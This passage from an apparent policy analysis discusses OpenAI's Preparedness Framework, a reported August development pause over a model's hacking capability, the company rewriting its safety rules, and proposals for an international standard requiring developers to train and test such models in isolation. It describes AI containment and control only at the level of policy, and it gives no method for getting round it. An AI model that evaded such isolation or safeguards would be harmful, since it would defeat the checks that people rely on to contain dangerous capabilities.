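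Such a commitment did affect OpenAI's actions in August. Forlini reports that the Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the Critical threshold, and that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. If so, a voluntary policy can change what a company does. But a company can also rewrite its own policy, and OpenAI was already doing so, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Although OpenAI was tightening its safeguards at the time, nothing in a voluntary policy prevents a later version from loosening them.

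The United States has no federal law that specifically regulates models with hacking abilities, and the Trump administration prefers a voluntary code of conduct, as UA.News notes. American companies that isolate their models therefore still have to consider rivals that may not do the same. An international standard like the one the scientists want could reduce that problem if it also applied to developers such as Moonshot. It could require them to train and test their models in isolation, but once they published the weights, it would have to apply to everyone who downloaded them.
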